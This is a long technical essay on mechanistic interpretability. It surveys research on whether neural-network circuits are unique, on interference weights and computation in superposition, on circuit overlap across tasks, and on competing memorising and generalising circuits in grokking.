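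When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates, perhaps because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

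The count of 85 probably overstates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues did not require these circuits to be minimal, so some may be the same circuit with a few useless connections added. XOR also has only four inputs (apart from some random noise) and two outputs, which makes it an easy test to pass. But they report that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also ask why one extra node should rule out an entirely different account of how the network works.

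A language model has too many subgraphs to check them all, so Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for two circuits that differ as much as possible. They found one circuit, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. For IOI, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both got every example right. Without either circuit, the rest of the model did no better than chance. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, though that is about twice as many as two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share. When they repeated the search 20 times, all 20 circuits had just 11 edges in common. They found similar results on eight other tasks.

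They conclude that there is no essential core that every circuit for a task must contain. Their results make me doubt this for IOI. With only the 11 shared edges, the network gets more than 90% of the examples right, and with only three of them, which form a path through a single attention head, it gets 86.7%. Without those three edges, the search no longer finds a good circuit for the whole task. So the circuits differ in most of their edges but share a few that account for much of their performance.

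Chen and colleagues reply that these three edges are not indispensable. Removing any one of them from the whole model hardly changes its accuracy, although removing any two lowers it to about 31%. They also found good circuits without the three edges when they split IOI into two tasks by the order of the names. This weakens the case for a core, but it also shows that the answer depends on what counts as one task.

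Which circuits count as correct also depends on the score. If we score the total instead of the answer in the example with three neurons, neurons 1 and 2 have a faithfulness of only 2/3, and the only perfect circuit contains all three neurons. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with a method called edge pruning. When they scored only the choice between the two names, the least similar pair of circuits from different runs overlapped by 6% (shared edges as a fraction of all edges in either circuit). When they required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34%, and the average circuit grew from 320 edges to 499.

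### Which neurons change an answer

Researchers often change a group of neurons to show that the model then gives a different answer. For example, a language model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

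Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the answer to the first step in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. But all 12 selected neurons were rarely needed. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

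In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the link with weak preference needs a proper test. The link does make sense, though, because many different small changes will be enough to alter an answer that is already close to changing.

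Intervening on these subsets is enough to change an answer, but they are not circuits in the sense of the previous experiments, where a faithful circuit is enough to produce one. Some of the effect may also be simple disruption, since activations from an unrelated question also considerably lowered the preference for the right answer. Still, the results show that a successful intervention on 18 neurons does not establish that those neurons form a unit.

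A separate experiment by Yavuz shows that the measured effect of a group of neurons can depend heavily on the type of ablation. In a smaller model, he selected 12 neurons that affected answers to multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. The group passed all the usual checks, since random neurons had no effect and the result held on new questions. But replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect.

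These activations barely change from one question to the next. Their average is around 2.5, and they typically differ from it by 0.12. Later layers rely on this nearly constant signal much as they would on a bias, so removing it hurts the model's performance. But the signal doesn't seem to carry any information about Paris or Stockholm. Zero ablation and resampling give different results here because zero ablation tests whether the model needs the neurons at all, while resampling tests whether it needs their specific values on this question. If a circuit is supposed to explain how the model finds the right capital, resampling is the relevant test, and by that test these neurons aren't part of the circuit.

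### Changing the examples or the method

The circuit a researcher finds for a task often depends on which examples of the task they use, though it shouldn't. Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, which makes no difference to the task, and edge attribution patching selected different edges. ACDC gave different circuits when they changed the order in which it tests the heads within a layer, which is arbitrary. The circuit also depends on the method. Li and Subramani compared two ways of scoring heads and layers, and the resulting circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% on average.

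In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) propose a way to remove the dependence on examples. They run a discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the nodes or edges that it selects almost every time. They can prove, with 99.9% confidence, that the selected parts would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples. If each example has a probability p of being left out of a subset, and a part must appear in more than a fraction τ of the runs, then r is log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down. For image models they mostly use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives 1.17 before rounding, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. With larger sets of examples, they reach guarantees for up to 59 changes.

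Circuits found this way are smaller. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the stable circuit has 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one at the same accuracy. This suggests that many edges in published circuits are there only because of the particular examples used to find them.

Anani and colleagues also report that their circuits are more accurate, but higher accuracy doesn't make a circuit more faithful to the network. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, an image classifier gets 7% right, while the stable circuits taken from it get 94%. Circuits that do so much better than the network can't accurately describe how it handles those photographs. They probably score higher because each circuit is for one class, such as crocodiles, and is tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would get a perfect score.

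A stable circuit is not necessarily unique either. The guarantee applies to one discovery method at a time, so two methods could each find a different stable circuit.

### Whether there needs to be one answer

One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what a network does. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to disable a capability may not care that a second circuit exists, as long as deleting the first one works. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, deleting either of the two circuits left the model unable to do IOI.

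This is a reasonable position when the rival explanations agree. The two formulations of mechanics agree about every experiment, but circuits that do equally well on a task can disagree when the inputs change. Drori ran the pruning method 100 times on a simplified version of IOI, which uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In all the training examples, the two people had different genders. A circuit could therefore be right either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of the 77 runs that did well on the training examples, many used the second rule and failed completely when both names had the same gender. The whole model got 81% of those cases right, so it can't have been relying on that rule. Anyone who wants to predict what the model will do therefore has to choose between these circuits, and can't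 do so from their scores on the original task.

The other response is to make the criteria stricter. Some improvements are clearly worthwhile, such as testing circuits on new kinds of inputs and replacing activations with values from similar prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for everything that an explanation leaves out. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition proposes a practical way to do this in a comment on Drori's post. When pruning deletes thousands of nodes at once, it can pick nodes whose effects cancel. For example, if one node adds 5 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 5, deleting both makes no difference, so neither appears to matter. In the proposed test, an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by restoring whichever deleted nodes it chooses. Restoring only the node that subtracts 5 would show that the circuit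 had left out something important.

No one has yet shown that any of these criteria leaves exactly one circuit in a language model, but they tend to make circuits larger. Requiring circuits to match all of the model's probabilities added edges in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and Drori needed more nodes after closing a loophole that let pruned models amplify weak signals. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to get small circuits when they replaced deleted activations with a range of realistic values instead of the average. Requiring the parts of a network to add up to its actual weights adds a different constraint, but many sets of parts can have the same sum.

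If the criteria were strict enough, only the whole network would pass, which is a unique answer but explains nothing. Researchers have to decide how much of the behaviour they want to explain, with options ranging from a three-edge circuit that is right 86.7% of the time to the whole network. The example with three neurons suggests why no subgraph may be satisfactory. The network uses all three neurons to reach its total, but any two of them alone would give the same answer by a smaller margin.

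## Circuits that share weights

Several subgraphs can each account for the same task, as the GPT-2 experiments showed. Conversely, one part of a network can belong to several circuits. How serious this overlap is depends on what the circuits share.

Two circuits share a node if both run through the same neuron, attention head or layer. They share a weight if that weight contributes to both. They share a parameter direction if both are vectors in parameter space that differ only in length.

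Suppose a network has only two weights, (3, 1), and is the sum of circuit A = (1, 2) and circuit B = (2, −1). The circuits share both weights, so deleting either weight damages both circuits. But A and B are perpendicular vectors, and subtracting A from the network leaves B. If B were (2, 4), it would point in the same direction as A, the network would be (3, 6), and you couldn't tell from the weights how much of the network belongs to A. Shared weights are therefore a problem for the view that circuits are sets of weights, but they are a problem for the view that circuits are directions only when the circuits also share a direction.

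Two circuits can share a direction in parameter space. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a network that must double two features but has only one dimension for storing them. It can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, then multiply by a single weight of 2. A value of 3 for the first feature becomes 6, a value of 3 for the second becomes −6, and the output layer separates them by sign. Any change to that weight that stops the network from doubling one feature also affects the other.

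One could reply that this network has a single doubling circuit that serves both features. Olah and colleagues find that reply less natural when features share only some of their weights. They suspect that circuits' weights sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum.

### Four paths through one neuron

Circuits can interfere with each other even if they share no weights. Suppose circuit A carries input x1 to output y1 and circuit B carries x2 to y2, where each input is either 0 or 1. If each circuit has its own hidden neuron, the circuits do not interact, and the input (1, 0) gives the output (1, 0).

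Now let both circuits use the same hidden neuron, with all four weights equal to 1. The neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2) and sends the result to both outputs. This creates unwanted paths from x1 to y2 and from x2 to y1, in addition to the wanted paths from x1 to y1 and from x2 to y2, so the input (1, 0) gives the output (1, 1).

With the weights listed in the order (input weight 1, input weight 2, output weight 1, output weight 2), circuit A is the vector (1, 0, 1, 0) and circuit B is (0, 1, 0, 1). The circuits have no weight in common, so their vectors are perpendicular. Each unwanted path takes its first weight from one circuit and its second from the other.

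Two circuits that share a single neuron can't be distinguished, because the neuron's activation is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). With more neurons, circuits can share them and remain distinguishable. Four neurons form six different pairs, so they can serve six circuits if each uses a different pair. Each input excites its two neurons with weight 1, and each output adds up the activations of the same two neurons, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU.

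Suppose only the circuit on neurons 1 and 2 is active. Its output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The circuit on neurons 1 and 3 gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the one on neurons 3 and 4 gets −1, which ReLU turns into 0. All six outputs are correct. But if the circuit on neurons 3 and 4 is also active, all four neurons fire and all six outputs switch on.

This network is right whenever at most one circuit is active and wrong otherwise. If each input is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, it makes a mistake on about 0.15% of inputs. A network that gave four circuits a neuron each and ignored the other two would make a mistake on about 2%. If each input is on half the time, the network that shares neurons makes mistakes on 89% of inputs and the other on 75%. So sharing neurons leads to fewer mistakes if the circuits are rarely active together.

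### Interference weights

If we multiply out the weights of the four-neuron network, each input has a connection of weight 2 to its own output and connections of weight 1 to the four outputs that share a neuron with it. Only six of the 30 nonzero connections do anything useful. The other 24 are interference weights, which exist only because the circuits share neurons. Someone who tried to read the circuits from the multiplied-out weights would have to recognise and ignore them.

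The unwanted connections can't be deleted one at a time from the real network. The weight from neuron 1 to the output of the circuit on neurons 1 and 3 carries two unwanted connections and also half of the wanted one.

Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. The first definition covers any difference between the network's weights and those of an ideal version with room for every feature. The second covers any multiplied-out connection that can be removed on its own without raising the loss. The two definitions can give different results, and both take a lot of computation to apply because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features.

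In their first experiment, they trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then trained it again from a different random start. The useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A researcher could have found the useful weights in these networks by looking for the large ones. This would not have worked in a second experiment, where the features had to affect each other in more complicated ways and many interference weights were as large as useful ones.

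In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers then looked for interference in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. They replaced its MLP layer with 4,096 learned features, plus an error term for what the features missed. They multiplied out all the connections among input tokens (words or parts of words), positions, features and predicted tokens, which gave 331 million connections. They scored each connection on effectiveness, which is how much the model's predictions change without it, and helpfulness, which is how much worse the predictions get.

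For example, the model sees the word ACETYLCHOLINE in pieces and should predict "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only do harm. The harm is small in practice because other parts of the model outweigh the connection, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best connections from "IN". When the researchers ranked the connections by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top group and "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

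The model's loss is 4.94 nats (a unit of information) lower than that of a uniform guess. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% still amount to about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of weights in the model. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many connections as the model has weights, made the model much worse.

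Better scores would probably not change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half were helpful on average, but most of those helped only slightly. The researchers estimate that the best 2.4% of connections provide 90% of the total benefit. That would still leave about 8 million to read, and the estimate doesn't account for the effect of removing many connections at once.

Individual features did become easier to understand. One feature responds to new lines in computer code, but its strongest positive connections come from positions in the text. These connections are misleading because other position signals, which arrive through attention, nearly cancel them. The most effective connections are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens. They show that the feature receives a signal for the right kind of code through attention, while the direct connections stop it from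 responding to anything but a new line.

So interference explains some of the clutter in this model, but not most of what makes it hard to interpret. The researchers suspect that tokens and learned features are the wrong units, and that the same model might have far fewer connections if they described it in terms of units such as languages or parts of speech. Switching to parameter components would not remove interference by itself, because components also pass information through the crowded residual stream. The model is also very small and was trained only briefly, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

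### Packing many small networks into one

A network computes in superposition if it carries out more computations than it has neurons, as the four-neuron network does on a small scale. This is harder than storing features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that, for some families of logical tasks, a network needs wider layers to compute every task than to only store the answers.

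*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) shows how to pack small networks that do unrelated tasks into one large network, even though the small networks have more neurons in total. Each small network gets its own randomly chosen subspace of the large network's residual stream. The residual stream has too few dimensions for all these subspaces to be perpendicular, so each small network picks up some noise from the others.

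Each neuron of a small network becomes a group of neurons in the large one, and each large neuron belongs to many groups. If two small networks are active at once and send conflicting signals to a neuron they share, that neuron's activation is wrong. Most other neurons in each group still have the correct activation, so the group's average is nearly right. The large network uses this average to compute the small network's output and writes it back to the right subspace for the next layer.

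This works only if few of the small networks are active at once, because each active one adds noise to the rest. If there are T small networks with n weights each, and at most k of the networks are active on any input, the large network needs roughly kTn weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of small networks that fit therefore depends on how many weights the large network has, not how many neurons. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the neurons but quadruples the weights, so about four times as many small networks fit.

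Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that "there is no superposition in parameter space". They mean that a network can't hold more independent operations than it has weights, even though a layer can store more features than it has neurons. Their argument applies to any construction, because specifying an operation takes some minimum amount of information and the weights can store only a limited amount.

This is encouraging for the view that circuits are directions. If there were more circuits than weights, the vectors of some circuits would be combinations of the others, and the network's weights alone wouldn't determine how much each circuit contributed. In Bushnaq and Mendel's construction, the large network's parameter vector is a sum of T vectors, one for each small network. But the argument from information shows only that there can be enough directions for all the circuits, not that training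 gives each circuit its own. It also doesn't rule out cases like the network that doubles two features with one weight. Those two operations are not independent, since "double both" takes no more information to specify than "double the first".

#### The corrected version

*Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected a mistake in the original calculation. With the first construction, errors grow too quickly from layer to layer. An active circuit causes small errors in the inactive circuits that share its neurons. In the next layer, these inactive circuits cause errors in the active ones, and there are so many inactive circuits that the small errors add up. A single-layer calculation leaves out this feedback because it only happens in the next layer.

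Let d be the number of neurons per layer in each circuit and D the number in the large network. Without protection, the errors would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. In superposition, Td is larger than D, so this factor is greater than 1 and the errors would eventually exceed the signal.

The new construction therefore requires inactive circuits to ignore small inputs, so that ReLU can turn their noise into zero. The −1 in the four-neuron network does the same job. The construction also ensures that neurons from two different circuits never have more than one large neuron in common. If z circuits are active at a time, the number that fit is then at most about

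T = D² / (z²d²),

again ignoring logarithmic factors. Since D² is the number of weights in one layer of the large network and d² the number in one layer of a circuit, the conclusion about weights survives the correction.

With D = 1,000 and d = 4, 250 circuits fit if none share neurons. The formula gives 62,500 if one circuit is active at a time and 2,500 if five are, but it leaves out constant factors and is meant for very wide networks. In a hand-coded test of this size, with 557 circuits that each rotate a two-dimensional vector five times, the average circuit did no better than guessing after the third rotation.

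Capacity also depends on how the network removes noise. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two constructions for logical operations in a network with D neurons. Hänni and colleagues' construction applies approximate error correction after each step and can handle about D^1.5 operations at a time, or roughly 32,000 for a thousand neurons. Adler and Shavit's construction applies a threshold after each step and can handle nearly D², or nearly a million for the same network.

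Linsefors expects any network that computes in superposition over several layers to use only a small fraction of its neurons for each circuit, because a neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets noise through. If this is right, it partly supports the subgraph view, because each circuit would be a fairly small set of neurons, although other circuits would use nearly all of those neurons too.

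#### A trained example

These constructions show what weights can do, but training may not produce such weights. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, about two of which were active at a time. Their test closes a loophole in an earlier version by Braun and colleagues that had let the network do well without superposition.

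With the usual squared error, the network learned 50 of the functions perfectly and did not learn the rest. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input uses five to seven neurons, and ten to twelve inputs share each neuron. To check that the set of neurons identifies the input, they moved one input's activations onto the neurons of a second input. The strongest output was then always the second input's. All the outputs are slightly too small, which limits how much an active input leaks into the outputs of inactive ones.

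This is very similar to the four-neuron example, and it emerged in training. But the network has only one hidden layer, so the errors that broke Bushnaq and Mendel's first construction don't arise. The result also depends on an unusual loss. It is still unclear whether language models do much of their computation in superposition. Counting neurons can't settle this, because several different mechanisms can explain why a layer has far fewer neurons than features (*The Ball and the Box*, 2026).

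### Overlap between the circuits of different tasks

In language models, researchers have mostly measured shared nodes. Li and Subramani found the same heads and layers in the circuits for unrelated tasks. They also measured how specific each circuit was to its task, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, IOI and school science questions. For each task, they took the accuracy the model lost when they deleted that task's circuit and subtracted the average loss from deleting each of the other five circuits.

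| Nodes of the circuit | Difference with the first discovery method | Difference with the second |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

For heads and layers, deleting one task's circuit had nearly the same effect as deleting another's. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, while the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%. So these circuits depended more on the method than on the task.

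In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP layers and three attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, while the other two attend to whichever words matter for the task. These 17 components are probably general-purpose parts that the model needs for almost any task.

Excluding the shared components often fails to isolate a circuit specific to one task. Li and Subramani compared the tasks in pairs and deleted only the components that belonged to one task of the pair. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the intended one. The exception was addition, where deleting the exclusive components removed 95% of the model's accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

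Earlier studies of related tasks had also found shared nodes. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for IOI and for a task about the colours of objects share 78% of their attention heads. This could mean that the model solves both tasks with the same algorithm, but Li and Subramani point out that two tasks can also share nodes because every task needs them. They found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions. The overlap also varies between models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the two tasks share five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

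*Circuit Compositions* (2024) found smaller overlaps between circuits for editing strings of symbols. Most pairs shared 20 to 30% of their nodes, but the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting, which are similar operations, shared 36 to 42%. One would expect this pattern if circuits reflect what the tasks have in common.

Circuits overlap less in their individual weights than in the layers they use, but more than chance would predict. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) compared circuits that each contained 5% of a model's weights. Two such circuits would share 5% of their weights by chance, but these shared between 13 and 18%. Some closely related tasks had surprisingly different circuits.

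None of these figures measures shared directions. Two tasks that both need a certain MLP layer could use different neurons in it, and Li and Subramani's results for neurons suggest they often do. Two tasks that share a weight could still use it as part of different parameter directions, as in the network with weights (3, 1). Circuits can therefore share many heads and layers and still be quite separate at a finer level.

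This sharing undermines the claim that a circuit made of heads and layers belongs to a task. Neuron circuits fit that claim better, although they are inconsistent across examples. It may be more accurate to assign circuits to operations, such as copying a name or recalling a fact, which many tasks combine in different ways. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse could help models generalise, and they ask whether researchers should replace the fixed subgraph with a "fuzzy" one that varies with the input.

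## Two circuits competing in one network

Most of the overlapping circuits discussed so far did different tasks, but a network can also contain two circuits that do the same task in different ways. Researchers often say that training strengthens one and weakens the other. To make this precise, we need to measure how strong each circuit is while both are in the same weights. The best-studied example of such competition is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later learns a rule that also works on new data.

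### Grokking and weight decay

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in small transformers. A common task for studying it is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs).

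Weight decay is part of the reason the network kept changing after its training answers were correct. It adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is the square of the parameter norm. Even when the network makes no mistakes on the training data, smaller weights that give the same answers therefore lower the loss. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other technique that discourages overfitting.

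### Strength and efficiency

In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed that weight decay favours the more efficient of two circuits. A network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score. An efficient circuit produces large logits with a small parameter norm. In their account, grokking happens if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but takes longer to learn.

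They modelled the network's output as a weighted sum,

logits = w_G o_G + w_M o_M

where o_G and o_M are the logits that the generalising and memorising circuits produce at a standard strength, and w_G and w_M are their actual strengths.

The model also has to relate a circuit's strength to the norm of its weights. If you double all four weights of the |x| network, it computes 4|x|, because each path from input to output multiplies two weights. In general, multiplying every weight by c in a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases multiplies its output by c^κ. To make the output w times as large, you multiply every weight by w^(1/κ). Varma and colleagues therefore took the norm of a circuit with strength w to be w^(1/κ) P, where P is its norm at strength 1. The weight-decay penalty is proportional to the square of the norm.

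In the model, both circuits give the same logits on the training data, so only the total w_G + w_M matters there. The best division of that total minimises the penalty. If κ is 2 or more, all the strength should go to the more efficient circuit. If κ is less than 2, each extra unit of a circuit's strength adds more penalty than the last, so the network should keep both circuits, with strengths proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). Varma and colleagues' simulation used κ = 1.2 and gave the memorising circuit twice the norm of the generalising one. At the optimum, the generalising circuit is therefore 2³ = 8 times as strong as the memorising one.

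The simulation represented each circuit's strength as the product of two numbers so that the generalising circuit would be slow to learn. Gradient descent changes each number at a rate proportional to the other, so a circuit grows slowly if both start near zero. The simulated network memorised first, and the generalising circuit began to take over at around step 2,500. There was no delay when both circuits had the same starting values, and the network never generalised when the generalising circuit was the less efficient one.

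### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

A simulation with these conditions built in shows only that they are sufficient for grokking. Predictions about real networks provide better evidence. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, unlike a circuit that has learned the rule. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below a critical dataset size.

If so, a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if its training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 sums. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. The change was sharp and came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because stronger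 weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. Most of their other tasks gave similar results.

Ordinary forgetting, where new material overwrites old, does not easily explain this result, because the subsets contained nothing new. The result also counts against the idea that a network groks by finding the right rule by chance, since these networks had already learned it.

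Near the critical size, a network can, according to the theory, settle on a mixture of the two circuits, which Varma and colleagues called semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six ended with middling accuracy on sums outside their training sets, and one reached 83%. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy only temporarily. A network trained on 1,532 sums stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%.

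The evidence for semi-grokking is weaker than for ungrokking. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training. Stable mixtures are also hard to reconcile with the scaling rule, because signals in their transformer pass through more than two weight matrices in a row. If the rule is taken literally, κ is then greater than 2 and the network should end up using only one circuit. The critical size also depends on the network's starting point. Networks reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 sums when trained from scratch, but with only 800 to 1,000 when they had already grokked.

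### What a circuit's strength would be in real weights

The simulated circuits are lookup tables (fixed lists of answers), and training changes only their strengths. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and note that the circuits in a real network are mechanisms it has to learn. No single weight in a real network corresponds to w_G.

The model describes a network exactly if its circuits use separate neurons. In the |x| network, doubling the two weights of the path through neuron 1 gives the parameter vector (2, −1, 2, 1), which computes 4 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One circuit now has strength 4 and the other still has strength 1. But if circuits A and B share a single neuron, as in the earlier example with two inputs and two outputs, strengthening one also changes the other's behaviour. Doubling A's two weights makes its own path four times as strong, but it also doubles the unwanted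 paths from A's input to B's output and from B's input to A's output.

On the podcast AXRP (2024), Daniel Filan asked Varma whether the circuits were two separate subgraphs or two settings of all the weights that the network somehow blends. Filan noted that blending a nonlinear network's weights doesn't simply blend its outputs. Varma replied that the model's assumption of independent circuits was "completely unrealistic", though it gave good predictions. He said the real circuits definitely don't occupy separate sets of weights. Much of the norm is in the same weights before and after a network generalises, far more than chance would predict. He thought this was probably because both circuits build on whichever weights happened to be large at the start.

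Varma also expected circuits to compete for weights and change form rather than just grow and shrink, and pointed out that a network can strengthen a circuit by duplicating it. With κ = 1.2, doubling a circuit's output by scaling its weights multiplies its norm by 1.78, while putting a second copy in unused weights multiplies the norm by only 1.41. Unlike scaling, duplication changes the circuit's direction in parameter space. So even if each circuit is a direction at any moment, w_G need not measure movement along a fixed direction throughout training.

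### Separating the circuits by frequency

Researchers have had more success measuring the two circuits' contributions to the output. They can do this for modular addition because Nanda and colleagues worked out the general algorithm. The network turns the inputs a and b into the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It adds the angles and gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer scores 1. With only k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, so the network adds the scores for several frequencies. Their main network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

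Memorised answers have no such regular pattern, so their contribution to the logits should be spread over many frequencies. Nanda and colleagues tracked the two circuits by removing from the logits either the five key frequencies or nearly everything else. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network fitted its training data without using the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000, removing them increasingly hurt its training performance, although the full network's test loss hardly changed. Test performance improved suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorising circuit. The generalising circuit had therefore formed well before test performance improved.

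These measurements support the claim that one circuit grew while the other declined, but they separate the network's outputs, not its weights. Varma and colleagues used a similar method. They listed the logits for every sum and every possible answer, about 1.44 million numbers, and projected this list onto 56 directions, one for each distinct frequency. These directions are in the space of outputs, not in activation space or parameter space. The researchers counted the remainder as memorisation because they didn't know how the memorising circuit works. They warned that the projection probably overstates the generalising circuit, since both circuits favour the same answers on the training data.

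In the finished network, the frequencies describe much of the structure in the weights. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the two matrices that lead from the MLP neurons to the logits, and the product was almost exactly a sum of ten terms, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Each term depends on one direction in activation space. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network do worse than a uniform guess. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a single frequency.

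One could therefore draw a fairly good subgraph for each frequency. But all five frequencies belong to the generalising circuit, and by then the memorising circuit has largely gone. The analysis doesn't show which weights held the memorised answers at epoch 5,000, when both circuits were active. In smaller networks, even the generalising circuit's frequencies may not show up in the expected weights. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied models with about 12,000 weights. For addition modulo 10, generalisation correlated with how periodic the outputs were (0.65), but almost not at all with the periodicity of the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers.

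People also disagree about whether a half-trained network contains two algorithms. The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* takes Nanda and colleagues' results as evidence that training builds both algorithms in the same weights from near the start. A commenter replied that adding or removing any piece of circuitry makes a different algorithm, so the network passes through dozens of them. Measuring frequencies can't settle this, because the logits would be the same under either description.

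### A competition between sets of neurons

In at least one task, the competing circuits are largely separate subgraphs. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on inputs made of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. The correct output was the product of three of these numbers, and the network had to learn which three by training on 1,000 examples. After the network grokked, six neurons were enough to reproduce all its predictions in three of the five runs, and eight were enough in the other two.

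Shortly before the transition, the weights of these neurons began to grow rapidly, while most others shrank towards zero. The rest of the network also became worse at predicting the answer on its own. In this network, the norm of a small set of neurons is a reasonable measure of the generalising circuit's strength. But the task needs very few of the network's thousand neurons, so the two circuits had little need to share any. Networks with fewer spare neurons may not separate the circuits as clearly.

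### Pope's hypothesis and Shah's objections

Before the efficiency account, Pope (2022) suggested a different reason why training favours general circuits in *Hypothesis*. Gradient descent reinforces a circuit whenever it helps with a training example, so circuits that help with more examples should outcompete the others. Pope compared two attention heads that each memorise one answer with a single head that stores both. Both examples reinforce the single head, and it has less time to decay between them. He proposed that small circuits merge into larger ones until one circuit does the whole task.

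Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the efficiency paper, objected that this would apply to almost any network. If small circuits can merge gradually, performance should improve smoothly, as it usually does in language models. Shah thought grokking happens when a task has no useful intermediate steps between memorising and the true rule. In his view, a network finds the general circuit fairly abruptly, then strengthens it slowly only because the gradients are already tiny. He admitted that he hadn't predicted Pope's observation that test loss began to fall thousands of steps before training loss did.

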